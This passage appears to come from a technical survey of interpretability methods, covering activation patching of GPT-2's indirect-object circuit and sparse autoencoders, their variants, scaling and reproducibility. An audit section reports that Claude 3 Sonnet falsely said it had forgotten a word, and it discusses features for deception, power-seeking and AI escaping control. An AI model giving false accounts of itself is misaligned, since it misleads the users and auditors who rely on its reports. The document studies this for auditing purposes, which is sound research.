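A circuit is a subset of a model's components that together produce some behaviour. The best-known circuit found by patching completes sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the park, John handed a ball to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for this circuit in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. On 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

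Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for this study and worked backwards from the output, replacing activations with those from sentences containing three unrelated names. They found three heads in the last layers that directly and strongly favoured the correct name. These "Name Mover Heads" attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. They then searched for heads that influence where the Name Movers attend, and found four that reduce attention to "John". They call these "S-Inhibition Heads", where S stands for the subject.

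The S-Inhibition Heads in turn depend on heads that are active at the second "John" and indicate that the name has occurred before. Some attend directly to the first "John". Others are induction heads, which normally continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed last time. Including two heads that make the correct name less likely and eight backup heads, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

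To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages over similar sentences. The remaining circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. If the explanation is right, the model should also struggle when "Mary" occurs twice as well. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's second mention, the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. Adding an extra mention of "John" did not cause this problem.

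The circuit failed a harder test, in which the same heads are removed from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the effect should be the same on both. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that violate this and found some for which the logit differences diverged by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original value. So the circuit can do most of the task alone but leaves out components that the full model can use. The task has since become a standard test, and researchers have also tried it on Mamba, a state-space model.

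### Heads that step in for others

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they named "Backup Name Mover Heads", had taken over the copying. They suspect the cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so encourages redundancy.

Such self-repair makes an ablated component look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research which found that the backup compensates for about 70% of the original effect. A head that adds 1 to the correct logit would then seem to add only about 0.3, which is usually still enough to notice.

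One remedy is to measure a head's direct effect by path patching, which keeps the outputs of other heads fixed. The Name Movers were first found this way. Restoring a head in a corrupted run also helps, since redundant heads behave like an OR gate, which needs only one correct input. Another option is to ablate a group of heads together with the backup heads that become active when the group is removed.

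### Mixed states, prompts and metrics

A patched run combines an activation from one text with activations from another, and the model may never have been in such a state before. In a mixture-of-experts model, the patch may also change which expert networks process the token. If the model then behaves oddly, that is weak evidence of how it works on ordinary text.

Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of this in the indirect-object task. On clean sentences, the Name Movers gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", making "John" the correct answer, these heads attended to "John" in the same way. But when they corrupted the second "John" with noise, the attention split between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads recovered the full logit difference after the name swap (a share of 1.04), but only about half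 of it after noise (0.49). The noise apparently disrupted the mechanism itself as well as hiding the name.

They therefore recommend replacing words with similar ones wherever possible. Both original runs then use natural text, although the patched run still mixes their activations. Setting activations to zero has the same drawback as adding noise, and *reward-lens* describes zero ablation as out-of-distribution by construction. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they used average activations over similar sentences instead.

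Activation patching can identify different components depending on how the prompt is corrupted, even when the prompts are natural. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they detected at most one of the three Name Mover heads. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with almost every variant of the method. The results differ because changing the second "John" alters which name is correct, while changing the first two names alters the names that the heads copy.

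Patching results also depend on the metric. Probability rises and falls exponentially with the logits, so a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. In the corrupted runs, the average probability of the original answer was 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two heads that work against the correct name when they measured probability, but found both when they measured the logit difference.

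The logit difference can produce false positives. The corrupted run strongly favours "Rome", so a patch that damages the model and makes all answers more equal will lower the logit for "Rome" and seem to restore "Paris". Researchers can detect this by checking the two logits separately. Heimersheim and Nanda advise trying several prompt pairs and metrics, and trusting a result more when it holds across them.

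The choice of metric can even change how good the model seems to be at the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on indirect objects, far below the 99.3% from Wang and colleagues. Part of the gap probably arises because Wang and colleagues only required the model to rank the correct name above the other name, not above every other token in the vocabulary.

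### An illusion in subspace patching

Patching a whole activation doesn't show which direction in it carries the information. Subspace patching tries to, by changing the activation along one direction and leaving the rest alone. To patch from run A into run B along a direction v of length 1, the researcher computes

x′_B = x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B)v

This makes the projection on v the same as in run A. Researchers often use an optimiser to find v, searching for the direction whose patch changes the output most strongly in the intended way.

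Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this search can find a direction the model doesn't use. The smallest case needs two numbers. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) in run A and (−1, 0) in run B, and the next layer reads only the second number. The first number distinguishes the runs but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is 0 in both. Now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so

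x′_B = (−1, 0) + √2·(1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch changes the second number from 0 to 1, which changes the output. It copies a real difference between the runs from the first number into the second, which the model had not been using. Patching the whole activation gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, even though the first patch makes it look as if v carried the information that the model uses.

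MLPs are especially prone to this because they map a long inner vector to a shorter output vector. In GPT-2 small, each MLP's inner vector has 3,072 entries and its output has 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the inner vector have no effect on the output. In the indirect-object task, Makelov and colleagues found a direction inside one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit.

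They found the same effect for facts, and showed that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight edit Meng and colleagues used. That would explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers where the facts did not seem to be stored. It also makes the successful edits weaker evidence of where GPT-2 XL stores its facts.

Makelov and colleagues call the direction an illusion, but they accept that a mathematically equivalent description would make it real. In that description, the layer contains two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel out, and the patch changes just one of them. But their results suggest that such a pair is likely in *every* MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and they find it implausible that the model represents the information in all those places.

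Subspace patching can still work. Makelov and colleagues also found a single direction that does represent the names' position in the indirect-object circuit, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the heads involved. They consider patches in the residual stream less prone to the illusion. A simple check for the illusion is to remove the component of v that the next matrix maps to zero, then patch again. In the two-number example, this leaves (0, 1). The runs don't differ along that direction, so the effect disappears.

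### Patching across written reasoning

The experiments so far concern one prediction after a short prompt. A model that writes out its reasoning produces many tokens before it answers, so its response is longer than a direct answer and the token positions in the two don't line up.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) addressed this mismatch by patching attention heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 32 simple word problems. In the clean run, a worked example in the prompt led the model to reason step by step. In the corrupted run, the example gave only an answer. They copied each head's output at each token of the written reasoning to the position right after "The answer is" in the corrupted run. Each token position took about 30 seconds on a single graphics card, so the total time grows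 with the length of the reasoning.

Patching a single head had no meaningful effect. Dura and colleagues then grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech and patched the three most effective heads for each group together. This moved the model's output considerably closer to that of the clean run. Activations from reasoning about a different problem had a weaker effect in the same direction, while random activations did not reproduce the effect. The random control used a similar procedure to pick its best heads, so this selection can't explain the whole effect.

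They also set the chosen heads to zero while the model reasoned. The table covers heads chosen by how close they brought the output distribution to that of the clean run. It gives the number of problems solved out of 32, converted from the reported percentages.

| Heads set to zero | With written reasoning | Direct answer | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Chosen by patching from the same problem | 0 | 4 | 3 |
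| Chosen by patching random activations | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Picked at random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

Disturbing the chosen heads lowered the score from 21 to 0, but disturbing heads that merely respond strongly to random activations lowered it to 4. Much of the drop may therefore come from disturbing sensitive heads. The chosen heads also matter when the model solves a bare equation, so they aren't specific to written reasoning. Dura and colleagues accept this and describe the heads as supporting several overlapping functions, including arithmetic and keeping the example apart from the question.

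The design also breaks the rule that the two prompts should differ in only one respect, because the clean run contains a different example and a chain of extra text. A patch may carry over any part of that difference. Dura and colleagues measured the effect of patching only on the first token of the answer. The results are reasonable evidence that information from the reasoning is spread over many heads, but they don't identify the steps of a calculation. Some newer models don't write out their intermediate steps, and *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) adapts patching to the latent vectors that replace them.

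## How sparse autoencoders split activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions from a large number of unlabelled activations at one site in a model. Researchers work out what each direction means after training, whereas they have to name a property before training a probe and choose two prompts that differ in that property before patching activations.

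### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, one for each dictionary entry:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each row of W_enc, with its offset in b_enc, works like a linear probe that has a ReLU in place of the sigmoid. The decoder then adds up the entries' directions, scaled by their strengths:

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of entry i and x̂ is the reconstruction. Apart from the constant b_dec, this is the sum that the linear representation hypothesis assumes. Researchers call an entry with its direction an SAE feature, whether or not the model itself has such a feature. The dictionary has more entries than the activation has dimensions, so reconstruction would be trivial if the SAE could use them all at once. The loss therefore has two parts:

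loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, scaled by λ. Ideally the penalty would count the active entries, but a small change in a weight usually leaves that count the same, so the count gives no useful gradient for training. The penalty uses the sum of the strengths instead. However, halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve this penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active entries. Researchers prevent this by fixing the directions at length 1 or by multiplying each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

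The earlier example with three features in two dimensions shows what the SAE can recover. If the encoder's rows and the decoder's vectors are both f₁, f₂ and f₃, and the offsets are zero, the strengths are the readings already worked out for this triangle.

| Features on | Strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | (1/4, √3/4) | 1/4 |
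| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

When one feature is active, the SAE reconstructs the activation exactly. When two are active, it halves their strengths, so the reconstruction has the right direction but half the right length. When all three are active, the SAE misses every feature but still reconstructs the activation perfectly, so a low reconstruction error does not prove that the feature strengths are right.

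The case in the second row matters more the more often it occurs. If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, then about 99% of the inputs with any feature on have exactly one. If each is on half the time, exactly two features are on as often as exactly one, and the SAE gets the length wrong on three out of eight inputs.

The penalty also affects which directions the SAE learns. Rebuilding the pair correctly, with strengths of 1 and 1, would incur a penalty of 2λ. But f₁ + f₂ equals −f₃, which has length 1, so a fourth entry in the direction −f₃ could rebuild the pair with a penalty of λ. If the pair is common, training favours an entry for "1 and 2 together". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) describes the same effect with a dictionary that contains "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle".

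### Training and dead entries

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer. They collected 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons in its MLP and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on them. More data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret, but some entries stopped responding to any input.

Researchers call such entries dead. Once other entries cover the common patterns, an unused entry can do little to improve the reconstruction, and while its strength is zero, the reconstruction error gives its weights no gradient. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead entries to match activations that the SAE was rebuilding badly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, initialize the encoder and decoder with the same vectors, as in the toy example,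 and add a loss term that trains dead entries to rebuild what the live ones missed. They found that up to 90% of entries died without such measures.

### What the variants repair

The penalty on strengths also makes the SAE underestimate them, which is known as shrinkage. Suppose only feature 1 is on, with a true strength of 1, and the SAE rebuilds it with strength z. The loss is then (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at a strength of 0.9 instead of 1.

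TopK, the design that Gao and colleagues use, drops the penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone. For each activation, it keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero, so researchers can choose the number of nonzero strengths directly. But simple and complicated activations get the same number. With k = 1 in the toy example, the SAE has to drop one of the two strengths when features 1 and 2 are on, and the squared error rises from 1/4 to 3/4.

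BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations. For example, in a batch of three, feature 1 might have strength 1 in the first activation, features 1 and 2 might each have strength 0.5 in the second, and no features might be on in the third. A limit that averages one per activation allows three strengths in total, so BatchTopK can keep the one from the first activation and both from the second. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch limit, because otherwise the features found in one text would depend on which other texts were in the batch.

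JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry. It leaves strengths above the threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero. With a threshold of 0.3, strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.9 and 0. An ordinary ReLU could remove the 0.1 with an offset of −0.3, but it would also lower the 0.9 to 0.6. JumpReLU is harder to train because moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing, so the optimiser needs an artificial gradient. Barez and colleagues say it gives the best reconstruction for a given number of active entries, if researchers can do the tuning it requires.

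In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) make the shape of the activation function trainable, which adds 20 numbers to each SAE. Starting from trained ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs for three language models, they improved reconstruction without using more active entries. Barez and colleagues caution that such gains do not reliably make an SAE more useful for other tasks.

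Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem, which is how the dictionary divides up meaning. As dictionaries grow, broad features split into narrower ones. Bricken and colleagues found one entry for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, in their smallest dictionary. With 4,096 entries they found three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that decode to readable text. Splitting can be informative, but a related fault called absorption makes entries miss cases they should cover. An entry for "starts with S" may not activate on the word "short" because an entry for "short" already includes part of the "starts with S" direction. Training for sparsity encourages this because it favors using one active entry over two.

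A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, rebuilds each activation several times, using the first m₁ entries, then the first m₂, and so on:

loss = |x − x̂(m₁)|² + |x − x̂(m₂)|² + …

The first entries have to give a usable reconstruction on their own, which pushes them towards broad features, while later entries can specialise. According to Martin-Linares and Ling, this substantially reduced absorption and splitting on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, while keeping reconstruction competitive. It takes more computation, and some entries are still redundant.

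### Finding a label

To label an SAE feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they share. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. One feature responded to a Python variable misspelt as "rihgt". It also responded to the same typo in two other programming languages, but not in ordinary English, so it was not a general typo detector. Because it also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs, the researchers labelled it "errors in code".

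A language model can check such labels in bulk. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four hand-picked features with simple meanings, on a scale from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for a clean match. Strong activations matched the labels very well, and weak ones less so. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security", because most of the time the bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues worry less about weak activations because the strongest have the most effect on the model.

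Checking whether a feature responds to every text that fits its label is harder. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a feature that is active only on apostrophes but misses many of them, while other features respond to apostrophes in particular contexts, such as "don't". Automated scoring can miss this mismatch. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that responds to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every "stop" still got a high score.

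Readable features could also come from patterns in the text rather than anything the model learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the SAE's features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

### Testing a label

A label based on activating texts describes when a feature is active, which is the same kind of evidence that a probe provides. To test what the feature does, researchers set its strength to a chosen value c and let the model continue:

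x′ = x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

Setting c to zero ablates the feature, and setting it to a high value steers the model towards the feature. The formula doesn't change the rest of the activation, including the SAE's reconstruction error.

When Templeton and colleagues raised the code-error feature to three times its highest natural strength, Claude produced an error message for correct code. When they pushed it far below zero on buggy code, Claude gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. Another feature seemed to represent addition. Raising it while Claude read a function that multiplies 1 by 2 made Claude answer 3 and explain that the function returns a sum.

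These interventions are good tests of the labels, because the labels came from texts where the features were active and correctly predicted the effects of activating them in texts where they were not. But the interventions used strengths several times higher than any natural activation, which can disrupt the model as noise or zero ablation can. The interventions show that a direction can produce a behaviour, but are weaker evidence that the model relies on that direction at ordinary strengths. Bricken and colleagues also ablated active features, which avoids the extreme values.

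### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

In 2023, researchers did not know whether SAEs would work on models much larger than a one-layer transformer. Within a year, Anthropic and OpenAI had trained SAEs with millions of features on their production models.

| Work | Site | Dictionary entries | Dead entries | Reconstruction quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | MLP of a one-layer transformer | 4,096 | reset in training | 79% of loss recovered |
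| Bricken and colleagues | the same | 131,072 | reset in training | 94.5% of loss recovered |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 1 million | 2% | at least 65% of variance |
| Templeton and colleagues | the same | 4 million | 35% | at least 65% of variance |
| Templeton and colleagues | the same | 34 million | 65% | at least 65% of variance |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million | 7% | loss of a model with 10% of the training compute |

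In the largest dictionary for Claude, 65% of the entries were dead, leaving about 12 million in use. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token.

The last column mixes measures that are hard to compare. For the share of loss recovered, researchers replace the activations with their reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text. They then compare this with the damage from setting the activations to zero. The GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2%, but zeroing the residual stream harms predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues therefore also measured the loss in terms of training compute and found that it was large. With the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

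### Transcoders imitate a computation

An SAE on the output of an MLP can list the features that come out, but it does not explain how the MLP produced them. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder with a different target. It reads the MLP's *input* and learns to predict its *output*:

z = ReLU(W_enc x_in + b_enc)

x̂_out = W_dec z + b_dec

The training loss measures the difference between x̂_out and the MLP's real output, and penalises activity as before. Each entry now links a pattern in the input to a contribution to the output, so researchers can replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace these links.

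Ordinary transcoders use a separate dictionary for each layer, so a feature that matters over several layers has to appear in several dictionaries. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this repetition because each entry reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer 10, for instance, is the sum of contributions from entries at layers 1 to 10. Researchers train all the layers together, which takes far more computation.

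With every MLP replaced in this way, researchers can draw a graph of which features influenced which on a given prompt. They keep the attention weights and normalisation factors from the original run and add a correction for the remaining error at each layer. These corrections guarantee that the result matches the original model exactly, whatever the quality of the transcoder. Barez and colleagues report a harder test on an 18-layer model. When reconstructions fully replaced the model's activations, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half the prompts. The graphs also don't show how the model computed its attention weights, since the method copies them from the original run.

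### Searching for causes in an audit

Before releasing a model, a developer may audit it for harmful behaviour, including kinds nobody has thought to look for. A dictionary has an advantage over a probe here. Training the dictionary takes a lot of compute, but the developer does it only once, and afterwards a prompt or two may be enough to find relevant features. Barez and colleagues recommend SAEs for open-ended searches, and probes or other methods trained on labels when the concept is already known.

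In a case study, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word. It said it had, which is impossible for a transformer with the word still in its input. They searched the features active just before the answer and found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. Raising it to twice its highest natural strength made Claude reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also led to a truthful answer. They already knew the original answer was false, so the SAE helped them investigate the falsehood but did not detect it.

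An auditor could also read too much into a feature's name. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, seeking power and hiding one's strength, but a model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel. Questions to Claude about itself activated a feature for AI escaping human control, but Claude may have needed that concept only to generate a statement that it was harmless. When safety depends on an audit, Barez and colleagues advise comparing SAE features with other methods and testing the features' effects by intervention.

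### Sparse parts, familiar activations and a harmless error

SAEs are built on the assumption that activations are sums of sparse directions. Training one can't confirm this, because it produces a dictionary for any set of vectors. Better reconstruction doesn't confirm it either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active entry per activation could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each activation its own direction, without revealing any structure. They also found that the error on real models seems to level off above zero as dictionaries grow. The remaining error might be noise, or structure that sparse directions don't capture. Other researchers have questioned whether SAEs find the same features when retrained, and whether those features outperform simpler methods.

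The activations at the site also have to resemble those in the training data, though some change is tolerable. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on text without conversations in Claude's chat format, yet many of the features responded sensibly to chats and even to images. But we can't expect the dictionary to have entries for patterns missing from its training data.

Finally, anyone who explains a model by its SAE features assumes that the reconstruction error doesn't affect the model's output. Suppose a later layer in the toy example computes ReLU(x·f₂). With features 1 and 2 on, its output is 1/2 for the original activation and 1/4 for the reconstruction. The effect can be much larger, because squared error measures how large the missing part is, not how much it affects the output. For example, if an activation has length 100, the model's answer may depend on a feature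 of strength 1 that is perpendicular to the rest. An SAE that leaves out only this feature still accounts for 99.99% of the activation's squared length.

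## Whether sparse autoencoder features are real and useful

Researchers claim both that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are the units in which a model represents information and that they help with practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests. Neither claim implies the other. SAE features could be good for monitoring a model even if they don't match the units it uses, and features that do match might still work no better than a linear probe.

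### Dictionaries of different sizes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into others). It compares eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

To test completeness, they copied single entries from a larger SAE's dictionary into a smaller one's. An entry with new information lowers the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, while a duplicate raises it, because the SAE then adds the same information twice. Entries tended to lower the error if their cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions scaled to length 1) to every entry in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds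 to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3.

Larger dictionaries fill some of these gaps, but they also contain features that combine simpler ones, so even a very large dictionary may not be complete. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of an existing one. It rebuilt each direction from about four of its own 2,304 entries. The direction for Albert Einstein split into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching feature from five options in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

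The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. So a small dictionary misses some features, and a large one merges features that the small one keeps separate. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include information about "Einstein" that the parts don't capture. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

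Splitting and absorption can also cause a dictionary's entries to differ from the features the model uses. In an example from Martin-Linares and Ling, an entry for punctuation splits into entries for commas, full stops and question marks. If the model uses the general category, no entry corresponds to it any more. In absorption, narrower entries take over some cases of a broad feature. Ablating the broad entry leaves those cases intact, so a researcher could underestimate how much the model relies on the feature.

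### The same training with another random seed

A random seed sets an SAE's initial weights. If the features belong to the model, SAEs trained from different seeds should learn nearly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two SAEs from different seeds, each with 32,768 entries, on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

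The entries of an SAE come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each entry with a different entry of the other SAE and maximizes the average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this measure, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

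Many of the unshared features are interpretable, so an SAE from one training run can lack interpretable features that appear in another. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicted where the feature was active, but the feature's alignment with its partner in the other SAE was 0.10.

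In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger version of the experiment, with 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature's decoder direction had a similar counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42% and 30% above, because they did not require the encoder directions to match and they used a different model, site and dictionary size. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. More training reduced the share of these rarely recurring features, but it levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

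The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing them also had much less effect on reconstruction and on the model's predictions, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to make up for the difference in frequency.

Gerasimov and colleagues explain the instability geometrically. The unstable features of one run point in different directions from those of another, but the two sets cover much the same low-dimensional region of the activation space. Several sets of directions can reconstruct activations in that region about equally well, and the starting weights determine which set the SAE learns. The same pattern appeared in an artificial dataset of 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single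 plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while features from the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, though they don't claim that it accounts for all of them in real models. Where it applies, an analyst can trust the region more than any single direction. Hu and colleagues use the finding to argue that the choice of unit of analysis is a hypothesis to test.

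The design of the SAE also matters. The table gives results for GPT-2 with 16,384 entries.

| SAE design | Active entries per token | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

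In this comparison, the SAE designs that reconstruct best also learn the features that depend most on the random seed. Researchers commonly choose an SAE by its reconstruction error, so they may end up with less reproducible features.

### Features from an untrained network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the automatic descriptions of the resulting features were still plausible. Bricken and colleagues had earlier trained on shuffled weights and got features that looked poor to human readers, but an automatic score may not reflect that difference in quality.

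Recurrence across training seeds distinguishes a trained model from a random one. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their sparse autoencoder training on a GPT-2 with random weights. Some feature descriptions still scored highly, but the share of features that recurred across seeds fell sharply, and this held for a wide range of similarity thresholds for matching features. Recurrence is only a minimum requirement, though. It shows that the activations determine a feature's direction, but the model may not use that direction.

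### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several TopK SAEs with different random seeds for each of ten language models. They ranked each SAE's features by importance, measured as the damage caused by zeroing each feature. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in an SAE trained with a different seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

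The cause is a small number of enormous values that transformers produce at a few token positions and in a few dimensions. Because of these massive activations, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. An SAE can rebuild a large value along one direction in many ways. Suppose the activation is (12, 0, 0). One entry with the direction (1, 0, 0) and strength 12 is enough, but so are two entries at strength 10:

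10·(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 10·(0.6, −0.8, 0) = (12, 0, 0)

With another seed, the SAE might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Each dictionary entry in the first pair has a similarity of 0.36 to each entry in the second, so none match. Each also looks vital when ablated. For example, zeroing the first entry of the first pair leaves (6, −8, 0), which has a large value in a dimension where the original activation was zero.

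Much of the damage in such a test comes from how the SAE divided up the activation. Delisle and Tan checked this in four models by removing only the part of each top feature perpendicular to the dominant direction, which reproduced 88–100% of the damage.

TopK doesn't penalise strengths, so it doesn't favour the single entry. A penalty on strengths does, because the strengths add up to 12 with one entry and 20 with two. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%.

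The dominant direction also inflates the usual measure of reconstruction. If it accounts for a share w of the variance, and the SAE rebuilds that part almost perfectly, then

share unexplained in all other directions ≈ share unexplained overall / (1 − w)

The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained.

One repair is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, researchers can instead exclude from the ranking every feature that points appreciably along the dominant direction. Features selected this way were also somewhat better for steering. In a test of whether patching five features could switch a verb between "is" and "are",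 the success rate rose from 0% to 9.0% in GPT-2 and 31.9% in Pythia 1.4B, but only to 4.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Massive activations don't explain seed dependence in general, since even with the repair only 44% to 68% of all features recurred. The result is also compatible with the finding that stable features contribute the most, because the features that split the dominant direction among themselves made up only about 1% of each dictionary. They rank at the top, where researchers look first. Two Gemma models didn't have the problem, and neither did the final layer of Pythia 1.4B, where the dominant direction accounted for 11% of the variance.

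### SAE features against ordinary probes

If SAE features correspond to concepts, they should make it easier to train a classifier under difficult conditions. A single feature might already represent the concept, so a few examples would be enough to find it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. Tasks included recognising front-page headlines, basketball players and logical entailment. They used Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text, and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

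Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five methods trained on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on their principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small MLP.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much a practitioner gains from having SAEs available. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plentiful, balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUROC was slightly lower than without SAE probes. They then made the task harder in four ways.

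| Difficulty | Range | Comparison | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best method with and without SAE probes | No gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Best method with and without SAE probes | No gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | SAE probe against logistic regression | No gain |
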